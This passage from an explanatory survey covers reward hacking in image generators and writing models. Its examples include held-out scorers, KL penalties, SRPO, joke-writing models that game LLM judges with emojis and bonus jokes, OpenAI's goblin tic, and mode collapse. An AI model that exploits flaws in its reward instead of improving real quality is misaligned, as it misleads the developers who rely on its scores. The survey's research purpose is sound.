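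This also lowered the aesthetic score, though it's unclear whether the pictures became less attractive. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, and GPT-4o may simply give higher scores to exaggerated colour. Human ratings of the trained generators' pictures could have settled this, but people judged only the 202 pairs.

### Held-out scorers as an alarm

Researchers test most remedies for reward hacking with other automatic scorers, called *held-out* scorers because training does not use them. If the training reward rises while held-out scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to its reward.

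In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) kept an image generator's weights fixed and adjusted each picture's starting noise to raise its LAION aesthetic score. After 500 adjustments, the aesthetic score had risen from 5.99 to 8.11, but the ImageReward score had dropped from 0.83 to 0.35 and the pictures had developed cartoon-like artifacts. Most of the drop came in the first 100 adjustments, when the aesthetic score had reached only 6.39, so a developer watching ImageReward would have had an early warning.

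A held-out scorer can also barely react to damage that is obvious to people. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO to produce legible lettering, and asked people to choose the best pictures from several versions of the model. The table compares the original with a version that the researchers call severely hacked:

| | Original | Severely hacked |
|---|---|---|
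| Chosen for quality | 33.1% | 8.1% |
| Chosen for matching the prompt | 26.7% | 9.5% |
| UnifiedReward, style | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| UnifiedReward, coherence | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| UnifiedReward, match to the prompt | 3.26 | 3.12 |

UnifiedReward's score correctly fell, but a developer could easily dismiss a drop of 0.05 or even 0.2. People also saw little gain in text accuracy from the hacking. They judged the trained versions equal 83% of the time, although the hacked version had an automatic text score of 0.95 and two others had 0.87. In another experiment, which rewarded correct objects and positions, UnifiedReward's score for matching the prompt rose in the severely hacked version.

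Scorers that share training data or components with the reward model are the least useful for detecting exploitation, because they can share its errors. Overlap with PickScore may be one reason why the held-out scorers failed to detect the near-identical pictures that Liu and colleagues' generator made after training on PickScore without a KL penalty. A scorer that rates each picture separately also can't detect repetition across pictures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reproduces figures in which the LAION aesthetic score was higher without the penalty (6.15) than with it (5.92).

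*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It measures drift and variety over 64 images per prompt and compares models only at equal reward, since hacking gets worse as training continues. It also excludes measurements that use the same image network as the reward, or a closely related one. These rules would make many comparisons between remedies fairer, but they don't include human judgments of image quality.

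### Staying close and stopping early

*PRDP* (2024) was early to show clearly how a KL penalty can limit reward hacking. It used the LAION predictor, which scores images without using the prompt. Without a penalty, Black and colleagues' method produced similar images regardless of the prompt. *PRDP*'s method, with a penalty, improved the aesthetic score and still produced images that matched their prompts.

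Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or just delays it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without a penalty show similar hacking at comparable rewards. Gao and colleagues found the same with language models, where the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

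Flow-GRPO's results look different. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) reports an ImageReward score of 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it, with object and position accuracy at 0.95 in both cases. The original generator scored 0.87.

The type of reward may explain the disagreement. A reward for drawing the right objects has a maximum that many different policies can nearly reach, so a penalty can favor one that stays close to the original model. Without the penalty, the policy may keep drifting after its reward levels off. An aesthetic score has no maximum within reach, so raising it usually means moving further from the original model. This would make the penalty less useful for aesthetic rewards than for spelling or counting rewards, but none of these papers tests that directly.

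The penalty also takes work to tune. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) trained two generators on PickScore and HPSv2 by direct backpropagation. SDXL made good images with a penalty setting of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and worked best at 0.1. Each trial took 32 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. However, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2 on several rewards and found that a moderate penalty reduced hacking early in training without lowering any of the final rewards.

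Newer versions apply the penalty more selectively. *GARDO* (2025) compares how the training reward and several other scorers rank the images in a batch, and penalizes only the images on which they disagree most. In its experiments, penalizing about 10% of images was enough to prevent hacking and left the rest free to improve. The method depends on the other scorers having different errors. It also updates the reference model during training so that the penalty doesn't halt progress, so the policy can gradually move far from the original model.

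Another method, DDRL, keeps the policy close to real data instead of a reference model. It penalizes KL(p_data ‖ π), which becomes large when the policy gives low probability to pictures that are common in the data. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, far more than for most remedies. The method requires a collection of pictures good enough to keep the policy close to.

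Developers can also stop training before quality falls, as Black and colleagues did by inspecting saved versions of their models. This requires a person, or a good substitute, to look at the pictures. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check for mild signs of collapse at regular intervals, at $0.015 per check. When it found any, the system removed the scorer responsible and returned to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. Stopping early limits how far the generator can drift towards unfamiliar pictures, but it does not remove the scoring error that selection favours from the first step.

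When pictures are made by adjusting the starting noise, Hwang and colleagues' method keeps that noise realistic. A generator learns to turn random Gaussian noise into pictures, so noise with a visible pattern can lead to unnatural results. Checking the mean and variance of the values isn't enough, because a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like standard Gaussian noise. The method also checks the *power spectrum*, which describes how strongly each frequency is present. In random noise, no frequency should dominate. The method shuffles the values before this check so that the result doesn't depend on their original order.

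With this restriction, the aesthetic score rose to 8.44, higher than without it, and ImageReward ended at 0.84, almost exactly where it had started. HPSv2 fell slightly, from 0.296 to 0.293. The restriction prevented the damage, but neither held-out score improved much, even though the aesthetic score rose by almost 2.5 points. Much of that gain could be harmless error in the aesthetic score. There was no human evaluation. Since the method doesn't change the generator, the user has to repeat the optimization for every picture, which took about ten minutes for the full 500 adjustments.

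### Combining several scorers

Several scorers are harder for a policy to exploit than one, because a flaw that raises one score may lower another. Combining scorers works only if they make different errors. In Hong and colleagues' tests, training Janus-Pro-1B on HPSv2 and an object detector together gave a realism score of 0.48, only slightly above the 0.45 from HPSv2 alone. The small gain makes sense because neither scorer reliably detects broken structure.

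Opposite biases in two rewards may not cancel out when the rewards are combined. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes combining HPSv2.1, which favours saturated pictures, with a CLIP-based score that favours underexposed ones. In its experiments, changing the weights traded one effect against the other without making the pictures look natural.

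Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums have a deeper problem, because the highest reward a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. A foggy street might never score as highly as a sunset. They describe ordinary training as minimizing

$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

with the same target C for every prompt, so the generator can approach the target for the foggy street only by exploiting errors. Strictly speaking, C doesn't affect the gradient of this loss. The more important point is that ordinary training has no stopping point for each prompt and keeps pushing the foggy street's score upwards.

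Their method sets such a stopping point. The original generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and four scorers rate them. The system keeps the *Pareto front*, the pictures that no other picture beats on one score while matching or beating them on the rest. For example, with only two scores, appearance and match to the prompt, suppose three pictures of a foggy street get (8, 4), (5, 7) and (4, 3). The front contains the first two but not the third, because each of them beats it on both scores.

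During training, the system compares the scores of new pictures with those on the front for the same prompt and pulls the weaker ones towards it. It chooses the targets for each picture by *optimal transport*, a method for matching two sets of points, which here minimises the total squared distance between their scores. Once GPT-4o has removed the scorers that show signs of collapse, the system also uses the best new pictures as targets, so that the generator can surpass the original 50.

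Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo this way. They counted how often a picture improved on several scores at once, because average scores can hide exploitation when one score rises and the others fall. On both scorers that remained at the end of training, 48.0% of pictures scored higher than the original generator's, against 36.2% for the best alternative. On all four scorers, the figures were 17.1% and 13.7%. These are clear gains, but few pictures improved on all four scorers.

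Ten annotators then compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging both appeal and match to the prompt:

| Ba and colleagues' method compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 76.3% |
| Training on the best single scorer, HP | 61.3% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Training on a weighted sum of four scorers | 79.6% |

Against the new method, the generator trained on the weighted sum did no better than the untrained one, while the generator trained on HP alone did much better. Adding weaker scorers to a good one may therefore be worse than using the good one alone. In the researchers' tests, HP predicted human choices with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for the CLIP score. But HP and one of the two test datasets came from the researchers' own group, so HP's advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

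The method adds little computing time. Preparing the fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer. But it needs differentiable scorers, and the prepared targets can only be as good as the original generator's best pictures and the scorers that select them.

### Scoring the same picture twice

Shen and colleagues try to cancel a scorer's bias instead of balancing it with another scorer's. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Their method, SRPO, scores each picture twice with the same scorer, adding a wanted phrase such as "Realistic photo" to the prompt the first time and an unwanted one such as "CG Render" the second time. The reward is the difference. For scorers based on CLIP, this is

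$$r(x) = f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2),$$

where f(x) is the scorer's list of numbers for the picture, and C₁ and C₂ are its lists for the two versions of the prompt. Anything in the picture that raises both scores equally has no effect.

Suppose a glossy picture scores 0.32 as a realistic photo and 0.31 as a computer rendering, while a natural one scores 0.30 and 0.26. The glossy picture gets the higher ordinary reward, but the natural one gets the higher relative reward, because the difference between its two scores is 0.04 rather than 0.01. Su and colleagues' CrossPairs similarly cancel a picture's general appeal when training a scorer. SRPO cancels it while training the generator, so it can use an existing scorer.

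The researchers also changed which parts of the generation process they train. Direct backpropagation usually adjusts the last few denoising steps, which mostly affect texture and colour. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished picture and has the generator remove a small part of it. Because the noise is known, the rest can be subtracted exactly, which leaves a picture clear enough to score even at early, noisy steps. When annotators picked the pictures that were most oversaturated, overly smooth or lacking in detail in a test with 200 prompts, they more often chose those from a model trained only on the last quarter of the process.

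For the main experiment, they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 using several methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation of 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last three columns show how often they gave the highest of four ratings:

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | PickScore | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
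| None (original) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| *DanceGRPO* | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score, but people rated their pictures excellent less often than the original model's. SRPO left the score unchanged, but people rated its pictures excellent far more often. Even PickScore, which was held out, gave SRPO about the same score as Direct-Align with an ordinary reward, although people rated SRPO's pictures excellent overall more than seven times as often. Someone relying on these two scorers would have had no reason to choose SRPO. Since Direct-Align alone didn't help, the relative reward must account for most of the improvement.

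Part of SRPO's advantage comes from using phrases to train for realism, which the annotators had to rate. The other methods were trained on HPSv2.1's general preferences. SRPO's developers, who include researchers at Tencent, also ran the evaluation. Still, aesthetics improved as much as realism, and training took 5.3 GPU hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

SRPO works only for qualities that the scorer can recognise from a phrase. It worked best with "painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training data. To get a Renaissance style, users still had to add it to their prompts after training. Training towards "cyberpunk", which was rarer in the data, produced grid-like artifacts, and most human ratings were close to those of the original generator.

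## How writing models exploit style and humour rewards

In image generation, a policy can raise its reward by making colours more vivid. Writing models have similar shortcuts, many of which take only a few words, such as ending a joke with a laughing emoji or comparing grief to something made of glass. If such a feature is more common in good writing than in bad, a judge that rewards it will often rate ordinary texts correctly. But the feature is much easier to produce than good writing. A model can add a metaphor anywhere, whereas fixing a story's ending may require changes to the plot from the first page.

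Suppose a model writes eight equally funny jokes, and two of them end with an emoji. The judge scores those two 6 and the rest 5. The average is 5.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so GRPO gives the emoji jokes an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The whole update from this group therefore favours emojis. A funnier joke could earn the same advantage, but if such jokes appear once in a thousand rollouts and emojis appear in every batch, the policy will learn to use emojis first.

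### Jokes with a language model as the audience

In an informal experiment, hobbyists used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first reward was GPT-4.1's rating of how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5. Qwen ended up repeating well-known jokes. Those jokes may deserve good scores, so the problem was mostly misspecification, because the experimenters wanted new jokes and the reward didn't measure novelty.

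They then switched to a more detailed rubric that also scored originality. The reward rose steadily and the jokes became absurd. Absurdity is an easy way to be original, because almost any random combination of objects is new. Qwen also started adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which raised the score further. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

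For the third version, the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 for a single humour score that took originality into account. The two best jokes now scored 9 out of 10, and one of them involved a timeshare in hell. The experimenters worried that GPT-4.1 was overrating jokes about people being scammed by the devil, so they restarted training from an earlier version of the model. The new run still produced absurd, "oddly profound" jokes, although no prompt had asked for either quality.

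A variation rewarded jokes for being unfunny. One of Qwen's leading entries came with a note saying that literally no one would laugh. Phi-4-reasoning scored 10 out of 10 for unfunniness with a question about a coffee bean, a long run of meaningless characters and a paragraph arguing that this was one of the least funny jokes in existence. The judge read the argument together with the joke, so it may have scored the argument. A developer can prevent this by giving the judge only the joke.

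A separate project trained a much larger model, Kimi K2, to write jokes. The project's developer first fine-tuned the model on 48,000 examples from social media and humour blogs, then trained it with reinforcement learning. To break humour down into properties that a judge can check, the developer had a smaller language model score each joke on seven criteria, including whether it used specific names instead of generic terms and whether it developed a single premise.

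After a few hundred steps, the model was putting laughing emojis at the end of every sentence, apparently because they raised the judge's scores. The developer added an eighth criterion that gave an automatic zero for laughing signals, hedging, comments about the joke itself and typical AI phrases.

Emojis are a good target for a ban because they are easy to detect and jokes rarely need them. But a developer can ban only what someone has noticed, and training then favours the next easiest feature to produce that the judge overrates. The original criteria can be exploited in the same way, because a joke can name three chief executives and commit fully to its premise without being funny. Rajendhran and colleagues' penalty for overwrought language had a related weakness. Recognising such language takes judgment, and their trained model still wrote plenty of it.

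Human data can contain the same shortcut. The Kimi developer had also tried DPO on TikTok comments, treating those with more likes as funnier. Some of the top comments, with 50,000 likes, were just rows of laughing emojis. People were presumably reacting to the video, so the likes were of little use for learning how to write a joke. In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini wrote a "funny" and an "unfunny" version of each text. The funny versions were long and frantic, while the unfunny ones were often closer to real deadpan humour. Training on those pairs would have taught the model that longer jokes are funnier.

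Neither project ran a controlled test with human readers. The first published a few jokes and the experimenters' reactions, and the second published 20 samples. These examples help show what the judges rewarded, but they don't show whether the trained models were funnier than the originals.

### Changing the judge

Prompting can change a judge's scores a lot. One reader of the first joke experiment asked Claude 3.7 to rate a joke, and it gave 6 out of 10. When the reader added that some jokes would be good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave 3 out of 10 and sensible criticism. Another person who tried to reproduce this got 7 out of 10, even though Claude again pointed out that the joke was disjointed. A harsher judge helps GRPO only if it also ranks the jokes better.

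Another suggestion was to average the scores of three different judges. As with image scorers, this helps only if their errors differ, and one informal check suggests that judges share some of them. A joke by o4-mini about looking for family history in a sourdough starter made no sense to the person running the check, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes. Gemini rated it only slightly lower. The check covered only one pair of jokes, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

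Comparing new jokes with human ones during training would not correct such a judge, any more than Narreddi's reference paintings could. Human texts may be more useful for testing the judge before training starts. A developer can collect jokes that many people liked, pair them with weak or meaningless ones, and reject a judge that often prefers the worse joke. A judge that passes may still fail on kinds of nonsense that were not in the test.

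### Goblins in ChatGPT

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. No benchmark revealed the change. OpenAI was already investigating verbal tics because of complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation.

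The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions explain part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. Using Codex, its coding tool, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The comparison amounts to calculating an uplift for each word w,

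$$\Delta_w = \text{mean reward with } w - \text{mean reward without } w.$$

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the uplift, but even a small one can matter. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin before reinforcement learning, and the word adds 0.2 to the reward whatever else the answer contains. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the odds of a mention under the optimal policy would be e⁴, or about 55, times as high, so roughly one answer in 19 would mention a goblin.

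### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The company concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

Proportional growth is plausible because the same parameters produce answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, it multiplies the word's probability by roughly the same factor wherever the word is rare. If the probability rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 under the Nerdy instructions, a probability of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere would rise to about 1 in 2,000.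 The company's account includes no test of this explanation.

Training a model on its own writing can spread the habit further. In the feedback loop OpenAI describes, the reward encourages a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a creature word. The word then becomes more common in rollouts. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word.

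Once the word "goblin" appears in supervised examples, a model can learn to use it more often without any reward favouring it, because imitation raises the probability of every word in an example. Suppose 1% of answers contain a creature word, and developers are twice as likely to select these answers for training as they are to select others. If the model reproduces the selected mix exactly each time, the share rises to 2.0%, 3.9% and then 7.5% over three rounds. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

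To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced creature words in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the habit and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

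The audit, the concentration of goblin mentions under one personality and their growth during training are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed. It is less clear how much of the effect came from direct transfer and how much from reused examples. Separating the two would require training otherwise identical models without the reward or without those examples, and OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

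### What a word audit can miss

Answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may raise the reward, so a positive uplift doesn't prove that the word itself did. A more direct test would replace "little goblin" with "small bug" in the same answer and score both versions, much as Moëll did with famous passages.

An audit is also much harder when nobody knows which words to check. With a 1% false-alarm rate per word, a search through 20,000 words would flag about 200 by chance. Someone would then have to rule those out and decide which of the remaining words matter. Even among the creature words, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, so filtering out all of them would have removed good answers.

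Counting words cannot detect every habit. A reward might favour ending each paragraph with a paradox, for example, and the paradoxes could all use different words. A developer could have a language model label such patterns and calculate their uplift in the same way, but the labels would contain some errors.

### Judges that reward literary nonsense

Some language models give high ratings to literary-sounding words even when the sentence makes almost no sense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10. The simplest version described a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera.

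Heilig then changed the text to include words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". He tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, and they consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning switched on.

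Asking a judge to think longer therefore does not reliably fix the problem. A policy trained on these ratings could earn a higher reward for adding jargon and phrases about whispering photons than for describing a street clearly. Heilig also found the effect outside fiction, where adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the model's evaluation of it.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The Star gives no average scores or number of trials, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, thinks people could exploit the effect, for example at academic journals that use language models to review submissions. But he doubts that people are very different from the models. Giving the same texts to human readers would show how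 much of the preference is specific to the models.

After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases. The model might instead have learned about the experiment from text on the web. Either way, recognising particular phrases wouldn't stop a policy from finding new nonsense that scores well, so anyone testing a judge needs new examples each time.

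Heilig also warns that such preferences can pass from one model to the next, because developers use models to judge each other's work. A model trained on these judgments could acquire the style even if its training data contained none of the original nonsense.

### Phrases that work at a glance

Human readers may reward a milder version of the same style. In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist examined fiction by DeepSeek R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. He calls the flashy phrases in this fiction "eyeball kicks", a term from the poet Allen Ginsberg. In one example, a jar of laughter breaks, and the sound collects on the floor like amber.

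Much of this style follows simple recipes, such as joining something abstract to something physical, or choosing from a small stock of images like shadows, echoes, whispers and rivers. Neither requires much knowledge of the characters or the plot. Such a phrase can be effective once, but it becomes tiresome when it appears every few sentences.

One hypothesis is that models learn to write meaningless metaphors because raters judge too quickly. Such a metaphor can sound impressive for half a second, before the reader tries to work out what it means. If raters with little training choose that quickly, they will favour these metaphors, and reinforcement learning will make them more common. Outsiders can't check this because the companies haven't published enough about how people rated these models' fiction, or whether they did.

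Heilig's results suggest that haste can't be the whole explanation, because a language model processes every word of a sentence and can still overrate it. The model might have learned to prefer ornate prose from hasty human ratings, but it might also have learned this from fiction and reviews that treat such prose as a sign of quality.

The second possibility has a precedent older than language models. *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations* applies a 2001 essay by B. R. Myers, a scholar of Korean politics, to AI writing. Myers argued that much prestigious literary prose "demands to be read quickly" and doesn't withstand slow reading. If he was right, models could have learned the style from admired novels without any help from raters. The article also cites a study in which people who didn't know who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's above those of famous poets for rhythm and beauty. Hasty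 reading could explain this, but so could a lasting preference for poems that are easier to follow.

An experiment could test whether readers prefer showy prose because they judge it in haste. Some readers would choose between a plain passage and a showy one after a few seconds, and others after explaining what each sentence means. If haste is responsible, the second group should choose the showy passage less often. If both groups choose it equally often, asking raters to slow down won't change the reward.

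### Slower and more expert reading

Careful reading is slow. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word story takes 12 minutes. Reading both stories in 10,000 pairs would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, not counting the time to explain each choice. A developer could use careful readers to train a reward model or check saved versions of a policy, but not to score every rollout.

Experts may also miss or even like the features that a developer wants them to catch. In May 2026, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize honoured five writers chosen from nearly 8,000 entries after several rounds of reading. According to UnHerd's *Invasion of the literary bots* (2026), the AI-detection tool Pangram then rated two of the stories as 100% AI-generated and a third as 92%. The organisers defended their judging as robust.

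These ratings do not establish who wrote the stories. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) finds many familiar signs of machine prose in one of them, including constant mentions of humming and silence and repeated "not this, but that" contrasts. But the critic thinks many of the story's sentences are too opaque for AI, which usually writes grammatically correct prose.

A similar dispute followed in October. *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that Pangram classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing as AI-generated, after rating all 25 previous winning stories and an earlier story by the same author as human. These ratings make it less likely that Pangram is biased against the prize's usual style, but it could still be wrong about the new story. The author's agency says that the work is his own, and the organisers' investigation was still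 open when the article appeared. If a model wrote any of these stories, expert readers selected a style that other readers consider obviously machine-written.

Judges also struggle to notice habits that are visible only across many stories. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* describes a competition for stories written with AI, in which many of the entries could be read as allegories about AI. None of the judges had expected this or was looking for it, even though chatbots' tendency to write about AI was already well known.

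One story about a machine in disguise may be good, and one goblin in an answer can be charming. Expert readers are therefore more likely to notice a tic if they see 50 outputs for different requests together and are also asked to list what the outputs have in common. Developers can then use the list to decide which words and patterns to check in the reward.

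## Loss of variety and rewards for novelty

A reward model or judge usually scores one output at a time, so a good story can score highly even if the generator has already written nearly the same story for 50 other people. Training can therefore cause *mode collapse*, in which a model's output narrows to a few similar results, even when every score is accurate.

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the average reward is highest when the generator gives its single best-scoring poster to everyone who asks for one. GRPO compares the posters in a group only by their scores, so it does not penalize near-copies for being alike.

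Training can also lose variety among equally good posters. Small scoring errors favour one style or another in each update, and a style that has become rare appears in too few rollouts for training to bring it back. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and judges matched the average human rating less well among answers that people rated about equally. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because correlations fall when the range of quality shrinks. But when a scorer gives equally good answers different scores, training still favours some over others for no good reason.

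A KL penalty helps preserve variety because outputs with equal rewards keep their original relative odds under the ideal policy π*. This protection fails if the reward itself is higher for common outputs.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human judgments contain exactly this preference. They call it *typicality bias*, and point to psychological research in which people preferred things that were familiar or easy to process. They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under the reference model, and write the reward (leaving out noise) as

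$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where α is the strength of the bias. The formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by e^{r/β}. The bias contributes a factor of π_ref^{α/β}, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has three equally good endings for a story, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The rarest ending falls from one story in ten to about one in 244, although nobody thinks it is worse. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the problem is misspecification.

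Zhang and colleagues' evidence came from HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher probability under a base model (one trained only to predict text) tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α as 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

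The direction of this result is more informative than its size. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias may be a preference for better writing. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, and the three endings would have probabilities of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.09. A reward model may use a different scale from HelpSteer's ratings, so the real exponent could be larger or smaller. People seem to favour familiar text, but these data don't establish that this is a main cause of mode collapse.

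Language-model judges could have the same bias, particularly if the training that makes a model write predictably also makes it prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by having the model from each training stage write stories and judge pairs of them. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

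### How alike the outputs are

Jiang and colleagues measured sameness by having 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

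Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, which Jiang and colleagues give as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline. To find a better baseline, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of the original paper's experiments. Answers are therefore more alike than the request alone explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

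Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor for time in 80.5% of 750 new responses and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the original project. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

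*StoryScope* has the human comparison that these studies lack. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, started with 10,272 published short stories and had a model infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote 51,336 stories from those prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, covering plot, characters, time and other aspects. Some of the differences were large:

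| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

The human stories were also more varied, lying on average 22% further from the centre of their group than a typical model's stories lay from theirs. However, many authors wrote the human stories, while each AI group came from one model, so this partly compares many writers with one. The similarity among the five models is more telling. Even the two least similar models were closer to each other than any model was to the human writers.

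Russell and colleagues also report that the human version was the rarest of the six stories for a prompt 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. They call a story rare if it is far from its 25 nearest neighbours. AI stories make up five sixths of the collection, so they have more potential neighbours of their own kind, which exaggerates the gap.

Removing clichés barely changes these patterns. A classifier that used only narrative features separated Gemini's unedited stories from human ones with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 95.5%. After Gemini edited its stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults, the classifier still scored 93.9%. Banning words such as "goblin" would therefore leave much of the sameness.

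### Before and after reward training

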